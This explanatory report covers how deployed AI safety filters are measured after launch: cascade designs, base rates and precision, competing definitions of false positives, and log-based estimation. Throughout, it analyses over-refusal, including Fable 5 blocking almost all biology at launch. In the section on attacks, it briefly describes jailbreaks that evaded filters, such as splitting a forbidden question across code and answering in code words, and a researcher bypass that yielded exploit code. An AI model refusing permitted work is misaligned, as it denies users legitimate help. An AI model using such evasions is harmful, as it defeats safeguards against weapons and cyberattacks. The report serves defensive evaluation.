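# Measuring How AI Safety Filters Perform After Launch

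## What is a deployed safety filter, and why do launch tests not settle how well it works?

A safety filter is an automated system that checks what people ask an AI model, or what the model answers, and can block or reroute the exchange. The main model can itself be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a filter is a separate program, usually much smaller, that can stop the exchange even when the main model would have answered. Providers aim their strictest filters at a few areas where they think a capable model could contribute to a catastrophe, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Filters are one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, also lists trained refusals and "offline detection", meaning a search for misuse after the fact.

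A deployed filter should be judged by how often it blocks harmless use and how often it misses harmful use. The test results that providers publish at launch mostly measure something else, though they look like measures of these two rates.

### From request to block

Running a large classifier (a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless) on every conversation is expensive, and nearly all of the money is spent checking harmless conversations. The usual remedy is a cascade, which runs a cheap check on every conversation and a better one only on those that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

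The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes internally while writing its answer. Reusing them takes almost no extra compute, so the probe can run on every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a retrained copy of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores the answer together with the question. The system then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and flags the exchange if the result is high enough. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

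This division of labour makes false alarms in the first stage tolerable. If the probe escalates a harmless exchange, the second stage can still clear it, and only some computing is wasted. If the probe passes a harmful exchange, it never reaches the second stage. The whole system can therefore catch only the harmful exchanges that the probe escalates, so engineers set the probe's threshold low.

OpenAI's filter, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a similar structure, but its first stage, a fast classifier, checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then places the answer in a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

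A flag is the filter's decision that a conversation is harmful, whatever action follows. The provider may block the request or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that biology requests that trip the filter on the Fable 5 model go to the weaker Opus 5, and the user sees a notice. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. A flag can also have later consequences at OpenAI, where accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one, which can end in a ban.

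### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each conversation falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the filter flags it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (right flags) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
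| Harmless | about 10,000 (wrongful blocks) | about 9,989,000 (rightly left alone) | 9,999,000 |
| Total | about 10,900 | about 9,989,100 | 10,000,000 |

A wrongful block is also called a false positive, and a miss is called a false negative. Six rates can be calculated from the table, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of all harmful use that the filter flags | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
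| False negative rate | share of all harmful use that the filter misses (one minus recall) | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| False positive rate | share of all harmless use that the filter flags | 10,000 of 9,999,000, or 0.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged use that is really harmful | 900 of 10,900, or about 8% |
| Prevalence | share of all use that is harmful | 1,000 of 10 million, or 0.01% |
| Flag rate | share of all use that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly | 10,900 of 10 million, or 0.11% |

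The precision surprises most people. A filter that catches nine harmful conversations in ten and bothers only one harmless conversation in a thousand sounds excellent, yet about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. The reason is that the filter gets 9,999,000 chances to make the rare mistake and only 1,000 chances to be right. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. In symbols:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

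Odds make this easier to see. Before the filter runs, the odds that a given conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but harmful conversations are so rare that it raises the odds to only about 1 to 11.

The same filter's precision would change greatly with prevalence. It would be 99.9% if harmful and harmless conversations were equally common, 90% at a prevalence of 1%, and 47.4% at 0.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the 0.1% case for a defence with the same two error rates. At the original prevalence, better recall would hardly help, since a filter that caught all 1,000 harmful conversations with the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only 9%. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have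 to cut the false positive rate about elevenfold, to 0.009%.

The cascade partly gets around this problem. Suppose the first stage in the example escalated 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, and that all 1,000 harmful conversations were among those escalated. The second classifier would then receive 550,000 conversations, with a prevalence of about 1 in 550 instead of 1 in 10,000. It could wrongly flag 1.8% of the harmless conversations it received, and the system would still wrongly flag only 0.1% of all harmless conversations. However, the ones it received would already have looked suspicious to the first stage, so they would be harder than average to recognize as harmless.

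A filter with low precision can still be worth using. Eleven wrongful flags for each correct one may be acceptable if the filter guards against biological weapons and a wrongly flagged user only gets an answer from a slightly weaker model. The same ratio is much harder to justify if flagged users lose their accounts.

### Why launch results do not carry over

A filter's precision depends on the traffic it receives, and so do its recall and false positive rate. Harmful requests vary, as do harmless ones, so recall shifts with the mix of harmful requests and the false positive rate shifts with the mix of harmless ones. A provider therefore can't rely on rates measured in the laboratory and a guess at the prevalence of harmful requests to work out the filter's precision after launch.

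*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows that how often a filter blocks harmless requests can depend heavily on which requests are used to test it. Schwarz trained probes on five open models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and fixed each probe's threshold so that it caught about 95% of a set of harmful requests. On 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test for excessive refusal, the probes blocked between 0% and 1.2%. At the same thresholds, they blocked between 69% and 99% of 70 harmless requests that each shared a topic and similar phrasing with a harmful one, such as a request to analyse a malicious program rather than deploy it. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts and 69 of the 70 other requests.

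The false positive rate that users would experience depends on how much of the real traffic resembles each set, which cannot be measured from a test set. Neither figure is therefore that rate. Schwarz writes, "Our cohorts do not estimate deployment rates." The 0.1% in the example could come from errors spread thinly across all users, or from errors in nearly every conversation of a small group of working virologists.

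Launch tests deliberately include a large share of hard cases, because easy ones would not show where a filter fails. OpenAI built the test set for Astra's filter from borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations in real traffic, cases that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. The resulting percentages therefore can't be used to forecast how the filter will perform after launch. OpenAI warns that error rates on a companion set of difficult conversations, which tests the model without its filter, are "not representative of average production traffic". The same system card reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on allowed 95.3% of the benign requests in a biosecurity test. Applying the remaining 4.7% to the 10 million conversations of the example would give about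 470,000 wrongful refusals, an unreliable estimate because most conversations have nothing to do with biology.

Balanced test sets also overstate precision when harmful messages are rare in actual use. A software firm commissioned Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) to audit a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. About half of the 2,332 test messages were harmful. Precision on the English messages was between 96% and 100%, depending on the type of harm. When Tuzhykov assumed that only 1% of messages were harmful and took the pessimistic end of each error estimate, the guaranteed precision fell to between 8% and 20%.

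The pessimism is warranted because the test was small. The service flagged no harmless messages for three types of harm, but with fewer than 120 harmless English messages per type, that result is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to 3.2%. Schwarz's perfect score on 250 prompts is likewise consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%. In the example, raising the rate from 0.1% to 1.5% would raise the number of wrongful blocks from 10,000 to 150,000. A test needs thousands of harmless cases to measure error rates this low, and launch tests of hard cases seldom include that many.

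Recall depends just as much on the mix of messages. The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 95% of messages written in the voice of a perpetrator and 64% of reports by bystanders. All the test messages were synthetic, and the service caught 94% of the harmful ones written by Claude but 68% of those written by Qwen, a model family that had supplied only a small control set. The Qwen sample has 28 harmful messages, so the 68% is a rough estimate. Still, the drop is a reason to worry that recall would also be lower on text from real people.

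The ranking of filters can also change between test sets and real traffic, so a buyer who chose by test score could easily pick the worse filter for the job. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, compares results on test sets that are 44% and 100% harmful with earlier results on real user traffic, where the harmful share was a few percent. Broad detectors that flag a lot do well on the test sets, but on the real traffic one of them had a precision of 11%, against 78% for a narrower detector.

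A large sample of ordinary conversations gives a better, though inexact, estimate of a filter's refusal rate after launch. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the filters refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A realistic test set can therefore bring a provider's estimate for harmless use within a factor of three.

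No such collection exists for harmful use, and attackers change their methods in response to the filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. That was a fair result against the attacks of the time, but further testing found two families of attack that got past the filter. In one, the attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden question through a piece of computer code and has the model reassemble it. In the other, the model answers in code words, for instance calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so a filter that reads only the answer finds nothing wrong.

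Results against hired attackers also depend on who the attackers are. For an intermediate version of the cascade, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Experts outside the programme found one, with much effort and automated tools. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. This is good evidence that the filter is hard to break, but it doesn't give a false negative rate, because the testers worked from a fixed list of questions and nobody knows how real misuse compares in number or skill.

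Finally, the filter that a provider tested at launch may no longer be in use, so any error rate for a system that changes needs to include the date it was measured. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, which means deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, but tuned for fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The maker of the service in Tuzhykov's audit released new versions almost daily.

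### Blocks leave a record, misses do not

The August announcement about Fable 5 gives the fall in fallbacks as a percentage, but for harmful requests it gives no figure, only that the new filter would still "generally trigger". The omission may be partly deliberate, but misses are also harder to measure than flags. Every flag creates a log entry and often annoys a user. The log doesn't show whether the flag was wrong, but it identifies which conversations to check. A miss looks like an ordinary conversation, and the person who got what they wanted has no reason to report it. In the example, the 100 misses are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 100,000.

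When graders, the people or AI models who decide whether a conversation was really harmful, check only the flagged cases, they introduce a distortion that medical statisticians call verification bias. Suppose graders read all 10,900 flagged conversations in the example and judge every one correctly. They find 900 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, which gives the precision exactly and the false positive rate almost exactly, since nearly all traffic is harmless. They can't calculate recall, because they don't know how many harmful conversations the filter missed. Recall is 90% if the filter missed 100 and 9% if it missed 9,100, but the graders would see the same flagged conversations in either case.

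## What counts as an error, and out of how many?

The table in the example classifies every conversation as harmful or harmless, which assumes a line between the two. Graders may disagree about a particular conversation, but even if they agree on all the facts, they need a rule for what the filter should stop. The provider writes that rule and can change it, so a published error rate depends on both the rule and how accurately the filter follows it.

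### Anthropic's line for cybersecurity

In July 2026 Anthropic published the rule it had trained Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to follow. The rule has four classes instead of two because much security work is dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders need the same skills.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filter to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware and other malware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | block all of it |
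| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | allow it |

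Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software, because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk class, a legitimate request differs from a criminal one in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a filter that reads only the conversation can't verify either.

Most of the safety margin consists of low-risk requests that the filter blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a filter will sometimes misjudge a request, so the company sets it to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, expecting this to frustrate users. Many of the wrongful blocks on Fable 5 therefore result from this deliberate choice rather than from malfunctions.

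### Three definitions of a false positive

Suppose a security engineer asks Fable 5 to check the company's own code for a well-known flaw that ordinary scanners already detect. The filter flags the request, which is low-risk dual use. The flag is a false positive if an error means flagging a harmless user, or flagging a request outside the two classes that the policy is meant to block. But if an error means flagging something the designers did not want flagged, the flag is correct, because they deliberately set a safety margin that covers such requests.

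Other requests divide the definitions differently.

| Flagged request | Judged by the user | Judged by the written policy | Judged by the designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer looks for a known flaw in the company's own code | false positive | false positive | correct flag |
| Intruder looks for the same flaw in someone else's code | correct flag | false positive | correct flag |
| Penetration tester works with the owner's permission | false positive | correct flag | correct flag |
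| Programmer fixes the layout of a web page | false positive | false positive | false positive |

Anthropic has used wording close to each of these definitions within about a month. In August, writing about biology, it described false positives as cases where the filter fires on "out-of-scope content". *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes them as cases "where the system flags benign content", and the *System Card* (2026) for the same model describes them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block".

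The choice can matter more than any plausible improvement in the filter. Suppose the 10,000 harmless conversations flagged in the example consist of 6,000 in the safety margin, 1,000 that are legitimate work in the high-risk class, and 3,000 plain mistakes. For the same 10,900 flagged conversations, judging by the user gives 10,000 false positives and a precision of 8%. Judging by the policy gives 9,000 false positives and a precision of 17%, and judging by the designers' intention gives 3,000 and 72%.

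Intention is the weakest of the three tests, because a provider can meet it by intending to block more. By this test, a student whose question about cell division went to a weaker model when Fable 5 launched was not wrongly blocked, because Anthropic had meant to block nearly all biology. Yet Anthropic itself called such blocks false positives in its August post. Judging by the user comes closest to what people mean by a wrongful block, and the example's 10,000 are counted that way, but it depends on facts about the person that a log rarely contains. The written policy is the easiest test to apply consistently, but under it a virologist's legitimate but dual-use request counts as rightly blocked.

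The definition of an error can also affect billing. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 states that customers pay for some requests that the filter stops before any answer appears, including biology requests. It adds that biology is among the areas with the lowest false positive rates. The same page advises professional biologists against using the model because the filter redirects a large fraction of dual-use biology. Both statements can be true if a virologist's blocked request counts as a correct flag, though the virologist who pays for it would probably call it a false positive.

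### When the line moves

A provider can also lower its false positive rate by permitting more uses. Anthropic announced that its cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives, "in part" because it now let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Under the July policy, searching source code for a vulnerability that no other model could find was high-risk dual use, so flagging that request was correct, but from September flagging the same request would be an error.

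Suppose the old filter flagged 100 requests, the new policy permits 40 of them, and better training clears another 20. Flags fall by 60%, but only a third of the fall comes from a more accurate filter. Anthropic's real proportions could be quite different, and without them we can't tell how much of the 60% comes from better accuracy. The announcement also gives the figure as about 60% fewer "interventions per session" in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Interventions include correct flags, so this matches a 60% fall in false positives only if nearly all flags were false positives or if correct flags fell just as steeply.

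The line also differs between models at the same company. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users of that model may scan source code for vulnerabilities, while exploit writing and penetration testing can trigger a fallback. If the filter on Opus 5 flagged the engineer's request, the flag would be a false positive on all three definitions. Comparing the false positive rates of two models, or two companies, is meaningless unless someone applies the same policy to both sets of conversations.

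### Misses of different weight

What counts as a miss also depends on what the policy prohibits. If it prohibits even authorised penetration tests, letting one through is a miss, although nobody has come to harm.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by the severity of what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only behaviour within the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

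A dispute in June 2026 showed how much this distinction can matter. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the filter and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the demonstration code. It concluded that the jailbreak was minor.

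That is the company's judgment of its own product, and it relies more on the comparison with other models than on the written classes. The July list classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, so under a literal reading, the demonstration was more than a breach of the margin. The comparison still seems the better guide to harm, since an attacker gains little from a model that does what free tools already do. Anthropic retrained the filter anyway. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

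To put such judgements on a common footing, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
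- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could come by the technique

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if no fix is in sight, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 whatever its other scores.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. A filter's misses can therefore become less serious over the years as other tools improve, even if the filter doesn't change.

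A provider could use such levels to weight its misses instead of just counting them. Suppose the 100 misses in the example consist of 90 at level 1, nine at level 2 and one at level 4, and a second filter misses 150 conversations, all at level 1. The second filter has lower recall, 85% against 90%. If each level is five times as serious as the last, the first filter's misses add up to 260 units of harm and the second's to 150, so the second is safer. If each level is only twice as serious, the totals are 116 and 150, so the first is safer. The draft's "several times" is therefore too vague to determine which filter is better.

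The scale would also need adapting because it grades jailbreak techniques, not conversations. Thousands of people can use the same technique. Breadth and discoverability already account for some of that spread, so multiplying the level by the number of conversations would count it twice. Many misses involve no jailbreak, only a plain request that the filter failed to recognize. Capability gain is probably the most useful of the four axes for weighting individual conversations.

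### Out of how many?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate, since it includes correct flags. But if harmful sessions are rare, the filter can't have flagged much more than 5% of the harmless ones. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of traffic, about a hundredth as much, but it covered a narrower set of topics and its rate wasn't measured per session.

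A session can be one question or a day of programming. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may send hundreds of requests in a session, and the filter checks each one. If the filter wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless requests, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag in a session of *n* harmless requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the example's error rate of 0.1% now applies to single requests, this chance grows quickly as *n* increases.

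| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The formula shows that the launch figure says little about the error rate per request unless session length is also known. A rate of 5% per session would mean 5% per request if every session had one request, 0.1% if every session had 50, and 0.01% if every session had 500. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had triggered the filter for various users and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. The formula helps explain these complaints, because someone who runs long agent sessions could run into these problems daily even at a per-request rate that looks negligible.

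Real errors are not independent, though, and tend to come in clusters. Anthropic warns on its help page that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation. If 100 sessions of 100 requests each contain ten wrongful flags in total, independent flags would usually affect nine or ten sessions, whereas flags would usually affect only two if each cause produced five in a row.

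Counting flags can also understate the disruption, because after a fallback the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the filter flags the tenth of 200 requests, that counts as one flag, or 0.5% of requests, but the weaker model may answer 191 of the 200. Counting fallbacks understates the disruption even more, because it misses some flags. Developers who use the model through its programming interface (API) get no fallback unless they set one up, so their flagged requests just stop.

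### Whose requests?

An average over all traffic doesn't show how errors are distributed among users. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* objects to the launch figure for this reason, arguing that the few affected sessions may belong to security researchers, chip designers and others for whom the model matters most.

Suppose the example's 10 million conversations come from 500,000 users with 20 conversations each. If the 10,000 wrongful blocks are spread at random, about 2% of users are blocked at least once, and hardly anyone is blocked several times. If the filter instead blocks every conversation of 500 virologists, only 0.1% of users are affected, but the model is useless to them. The rate per conversation is 0.1% in both cases, but the rate per user is twenty times lower in the case most people would consider worse. A provider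 should therefore also publish how many users the filter blocks repeatedly.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) describes a safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with building frontier language models without notifying the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations", according to the passage quoted in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The safeguard would affect about 30% of those organizations' traffic if they sent an average amount, and about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

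The filter's trigger rate also varies by topic. At launch it blocked almost all biology queries but triggered in under 5% of sessions overall, so a biologist and a typical user would have had very different experiences. In Anthropic's testing, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but its effect on total fallbacks depends on what share of them were about biology. On a product where biology caused 80% of fallbacks, the total would fall by 68%. On one where it caused 10%, as might be true of a programming tool, the total would fall by 8.5%, and most users would notice nothing.

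By September, Anthropic was describing the 85% as a fall in how often the filter fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than an 85% fall in all biology fallbacks. If these requests had made up 80% of biology fallbacks and the rest had stayed the same, all biology fallbacks would have fallen by 68%. Both claims can be true only if nearly all the original biology fallbacks came from these requests, or if other biology fallbacks fell by about as much.

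Misses need a denominator too, and the choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. The filter in the example misses 10% of harmful conversations. An attacker who needs only one success and makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting through. An attacker whose plan has five steps, each of which must get past the filter on the first try, has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Neither calculation is realistic, because attackers learn from failure and the filter tends to repeat its mistakes. Some tests avoid the problem by counting completed tasks. In one that Anthropic ran before launching Fable 5, an automated attacker had 400 turns to finish a short hacking task and could rewind or start again whenever the filter blocked it.

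## How can a provider measure wrongful blocks from its own logs?

Once a provider has decided what counts as an error and whether to count requests, conversations or users, it can start by counting flags and add other methods as it needs more detail.

### Counting flags and grading a sample

The filter in the example flags 10,900 of 10 million conversations. Every wrongful block is a flag, so the false positive rate can't be higher than about 0.11%. The provider can calculate this ceiling without sampling or judging any conversations.

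The log has to record every disruption. When the cybersecurity filter in OpenAI's programming tool Codex flags a request, Codex sends it to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that after repeated flags OpenAI may reroute all of an account's requests, whatever they contain. Counting flags would miss most of these rerouted requests, so it is safer to count every request that went to a different model from the one the user chose.

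To separate right flags from wrong ones, someone has to read them. Suppose graders draw 500 of the 10,900 flagged conversations at random and find that 41 are harmful. The estimated precision *p* is 8.2%, and the 95% margin of error for a sample of *n* is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.082 × 0.918 / 500) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The precision is therefore probably between 5.8% and 10.6%. The false positive rate follows from it:

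false positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

This gives a false positive rate of 0.100%, with a range of only 0.097% to 0.103%. The estimate of correct flags from the same 500 conversations is much less precise, ranging from about 630 to 1,160. The margin of 2.4 percentage points is large relative to the 8% of flags that were correct but small relative to the 92% that were wrong, and the false positive rate depends on the 92%.

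The formula also contains the prevalence, which the provider doesn't know because it doesn't know how much harmful use it missed. This uncertainty hardly affects the false positive rate when nearly all traffic is harmless. If the 10 million conversations included 10,000 harmful ones instead of 1,000, the number of harmless ones would fall from 9,999,000 to 9,990,000, and the false positive rate would change by less than a thousandth of its value.

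Grading mistakes also have little effect on the false positive rate. If graders overlooked half of the harmful conversations and the real precision was 16%, the rate would still be 0.09%. The definition of an error matters more: under the three definitions compared earlier, the same flags give a rate of 0.1% by the user's judgment, 0.09% by the written policy and 0.03% by the designers' intention.

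Grading matters more when most of a filter's flags are right. If 90% were right, grading a sample of 500 flags would give a wrongful share of 10%, plus or minus 2.6 points, so the estimated false positive rate could be off by about a quarter.

The sample must be random, because conversations that users complained about, or that the filter scored highest, would give a different precision. If a few users account for most of the errors, a random sample still describes the month it came from, but it may predict the next month poorly because those users may be doing something else by then.

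An overall sample also includes too few conversations from small groups to measure precision reliably for each one. If 5% of flagged conversations concern virology, a sample of 500 contains about 25 of them, and the margin of error on their precision is about 11 points. A provider that wants to know how its filter treats virologists has to sample virology conversations separately. Two filters with the same overall refusal rate can also treat groups differently. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and a separate classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

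### Running a new filter silently

Before replacing a filter, a provider can test the new one on live traffic in a shadow deployment, where the new filter only records what it would have flagged while the old one continues to block requests. Since both filters check the same conversations, graders can concentrate on those where the two disagree. In the example, the result might look like this.

| | New filter flags | New filter does not flag |
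|---|---|---|
| Old filter flags | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Old filter does not flag | 900 | 9,988,200 |

Suppose graders read all 900 conversations that only the new filter flagged and find 20 harmful ones. They also read a random 500 of the 5,900 that only the old filter flagged and find three harmful ones. The new filter would then make about 5,000 fewer wrongful blocks, halving the false positive rate.

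The effect on harmful use is much less certain. Three of the 500 graded conversations were harmful, so the new filter lets through an estimated 35 harmful conversations that the old one flagged, but the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 103. The new filter also catches 20 that the old one missed, so the net change in correct flags is between a gain of 13 and a loss of 83. Since the example has 1,000 harmful conversations, recall could rise by about one percentage point or fall by about eight. The provider could narrow this range by grading more of the 5,900, but it would still learn only the difference between the two filters, because nobody reads the harmful conversations that both miss.

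A silent run doesn't show how people would respond to the new filter. A user it would have stopped carries on, so the same topic may trigger it several more times in a conversation that a real block would have ended or moved to a weaker model. Counting only the first flag in each conversation reduces this overcounting. Attackers also don't adapt during a silent run, since they can't tell that the new filter exists.

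### Replaying stored traffic

A silent run must continue until enough traffic has arrived. Replaying stored conversations is quicker, and engineers can test several versions of a filter, or several thresholds, on the same conversations. Replay is possible only where the provider may keep them, which some customers' contracts forbid.

Replay takes more compute for probes because they read numbers from inside the main model. A text log doesn't contain those numbers, so the provider has to run the main model over the stored text again. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved copies of the numbers in and out of storage cost more than recomputing them.

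Stored traffic also becomes outdated. Its answers come from an earlier model, and users wrote their requests knowing what that model could do and what its filter would block. If the old filter cut a conversation short, nobody knows how the conversation would have continued.

### Assigning users at random

A provider can measure how a new filter affects users by randomly assigning some users to the old filter and others to the new one, then comparing how many in each group finish their work, retry a blocked request, complain or leave. Assigning users is better than assigning conversations, because someone who is blocked in one conversation may open another and get the other filter.

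Randomised comparisons need a lot of traffic when flags are rare. If the new filter cuts the flag rate by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, the provider needs about 1.5 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the flags cluster in a few users. A silent run could detect the same fall with about 160,000 conversations if the old filter alone flagged 0.015% of them and the new one alone 0.005%. It needs fewer because both filters run on the same conversations, so differences between two groups of users don't add noise. It therefore makes sense to measure flag rates silently and keep random assignment for questions about behaviour.

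Random assignment also carries a security risk, because an attacker with several accounts could find out which one had the weaker filter and use it. A provider can't reasonably leave a random group without a filter against biological weapons, but it could compare a wider and a narrower safety margin if it considers both safe enough.

### What providers have published

Anthropic has published several measurements on real traffic, and they count different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first filter of this kind. Its successor is the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 covers cybersecurity.

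| Source | Result | What it counts | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 points | refusals added to those the model makes by itself | stored sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% | everything the filter flags | silent run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 |
| Anthropic's system card | fewer blocks than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 | blocked sessions among those an AI model graded as purely defensive | sample of traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
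| Anthropic's launch announcement | about 60% fewer | cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | not stated |

The 0.38-point rise in the first row amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement of the study describes the rise as not statistically significant. But a 95% interval centred on 0.38 that includes zero also includes 0.76, so the sample couldn't distinguish a filter that added no refusals from one that added twice the reported number.

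The test was also weak because it treated the refusal rates with and without the filter as coming from separate samples, although both came from the same 5,000 conversations. If the filter caused all 19 extra refusals, the confidence interval for the increase would run from 0.23% to 0.59%, which excludes zero. But some of the 19 may be due to chance, because a model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next.

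The size of the rise was partly a design choice. Sharma and colleagues set the filter's thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while adding at most 0.5 points to refusals in WildChat conversations of several turns. Refusals on Claude.ai then rose by 0.38 points, just under that limit. An early prototype, tuned for robustness, had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The range of topics also mattered. The filter behind the 0.38-point rise covered only chemical weapons. A version built by the same method to also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The rise was also more noticeable on chemistry questions.

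Cunningham and colleagues compare their total flag rate of 0.05% with what they call "a refusal rate of 0.38%", an older figure that is actually a net increase in refusals. The comparison suggests an almost eightfold improvement. On this count it is, if anything, unfair to the new system, because a total flag rate includes requests that the model would have refused anyway.

The difference in units may distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because the older study sampled conversations and the newer one reports the share of queries. If a typical conversation had eight queries and flags were independent, flags on 0.05% of queries would affect 0.4% of conversations, and the improvement would disappear. Real flags cluster, so the share of conversations affected is probably between 0.05% and 0.4%.

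A comparison within the 2026 paper avoids some of these problems. Its version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, while the cascade refused 0.050%, about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the cascade, at just under 0.04%. The cascade mainly improved cost and robustness. The comparison is still loose, because the four systems guarded three different models. The paper also describes the measurement in two ways, as a month-long silent run for the cascade and as the first week after deployment for all four systems.

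### Defensive work on Fable 5.1

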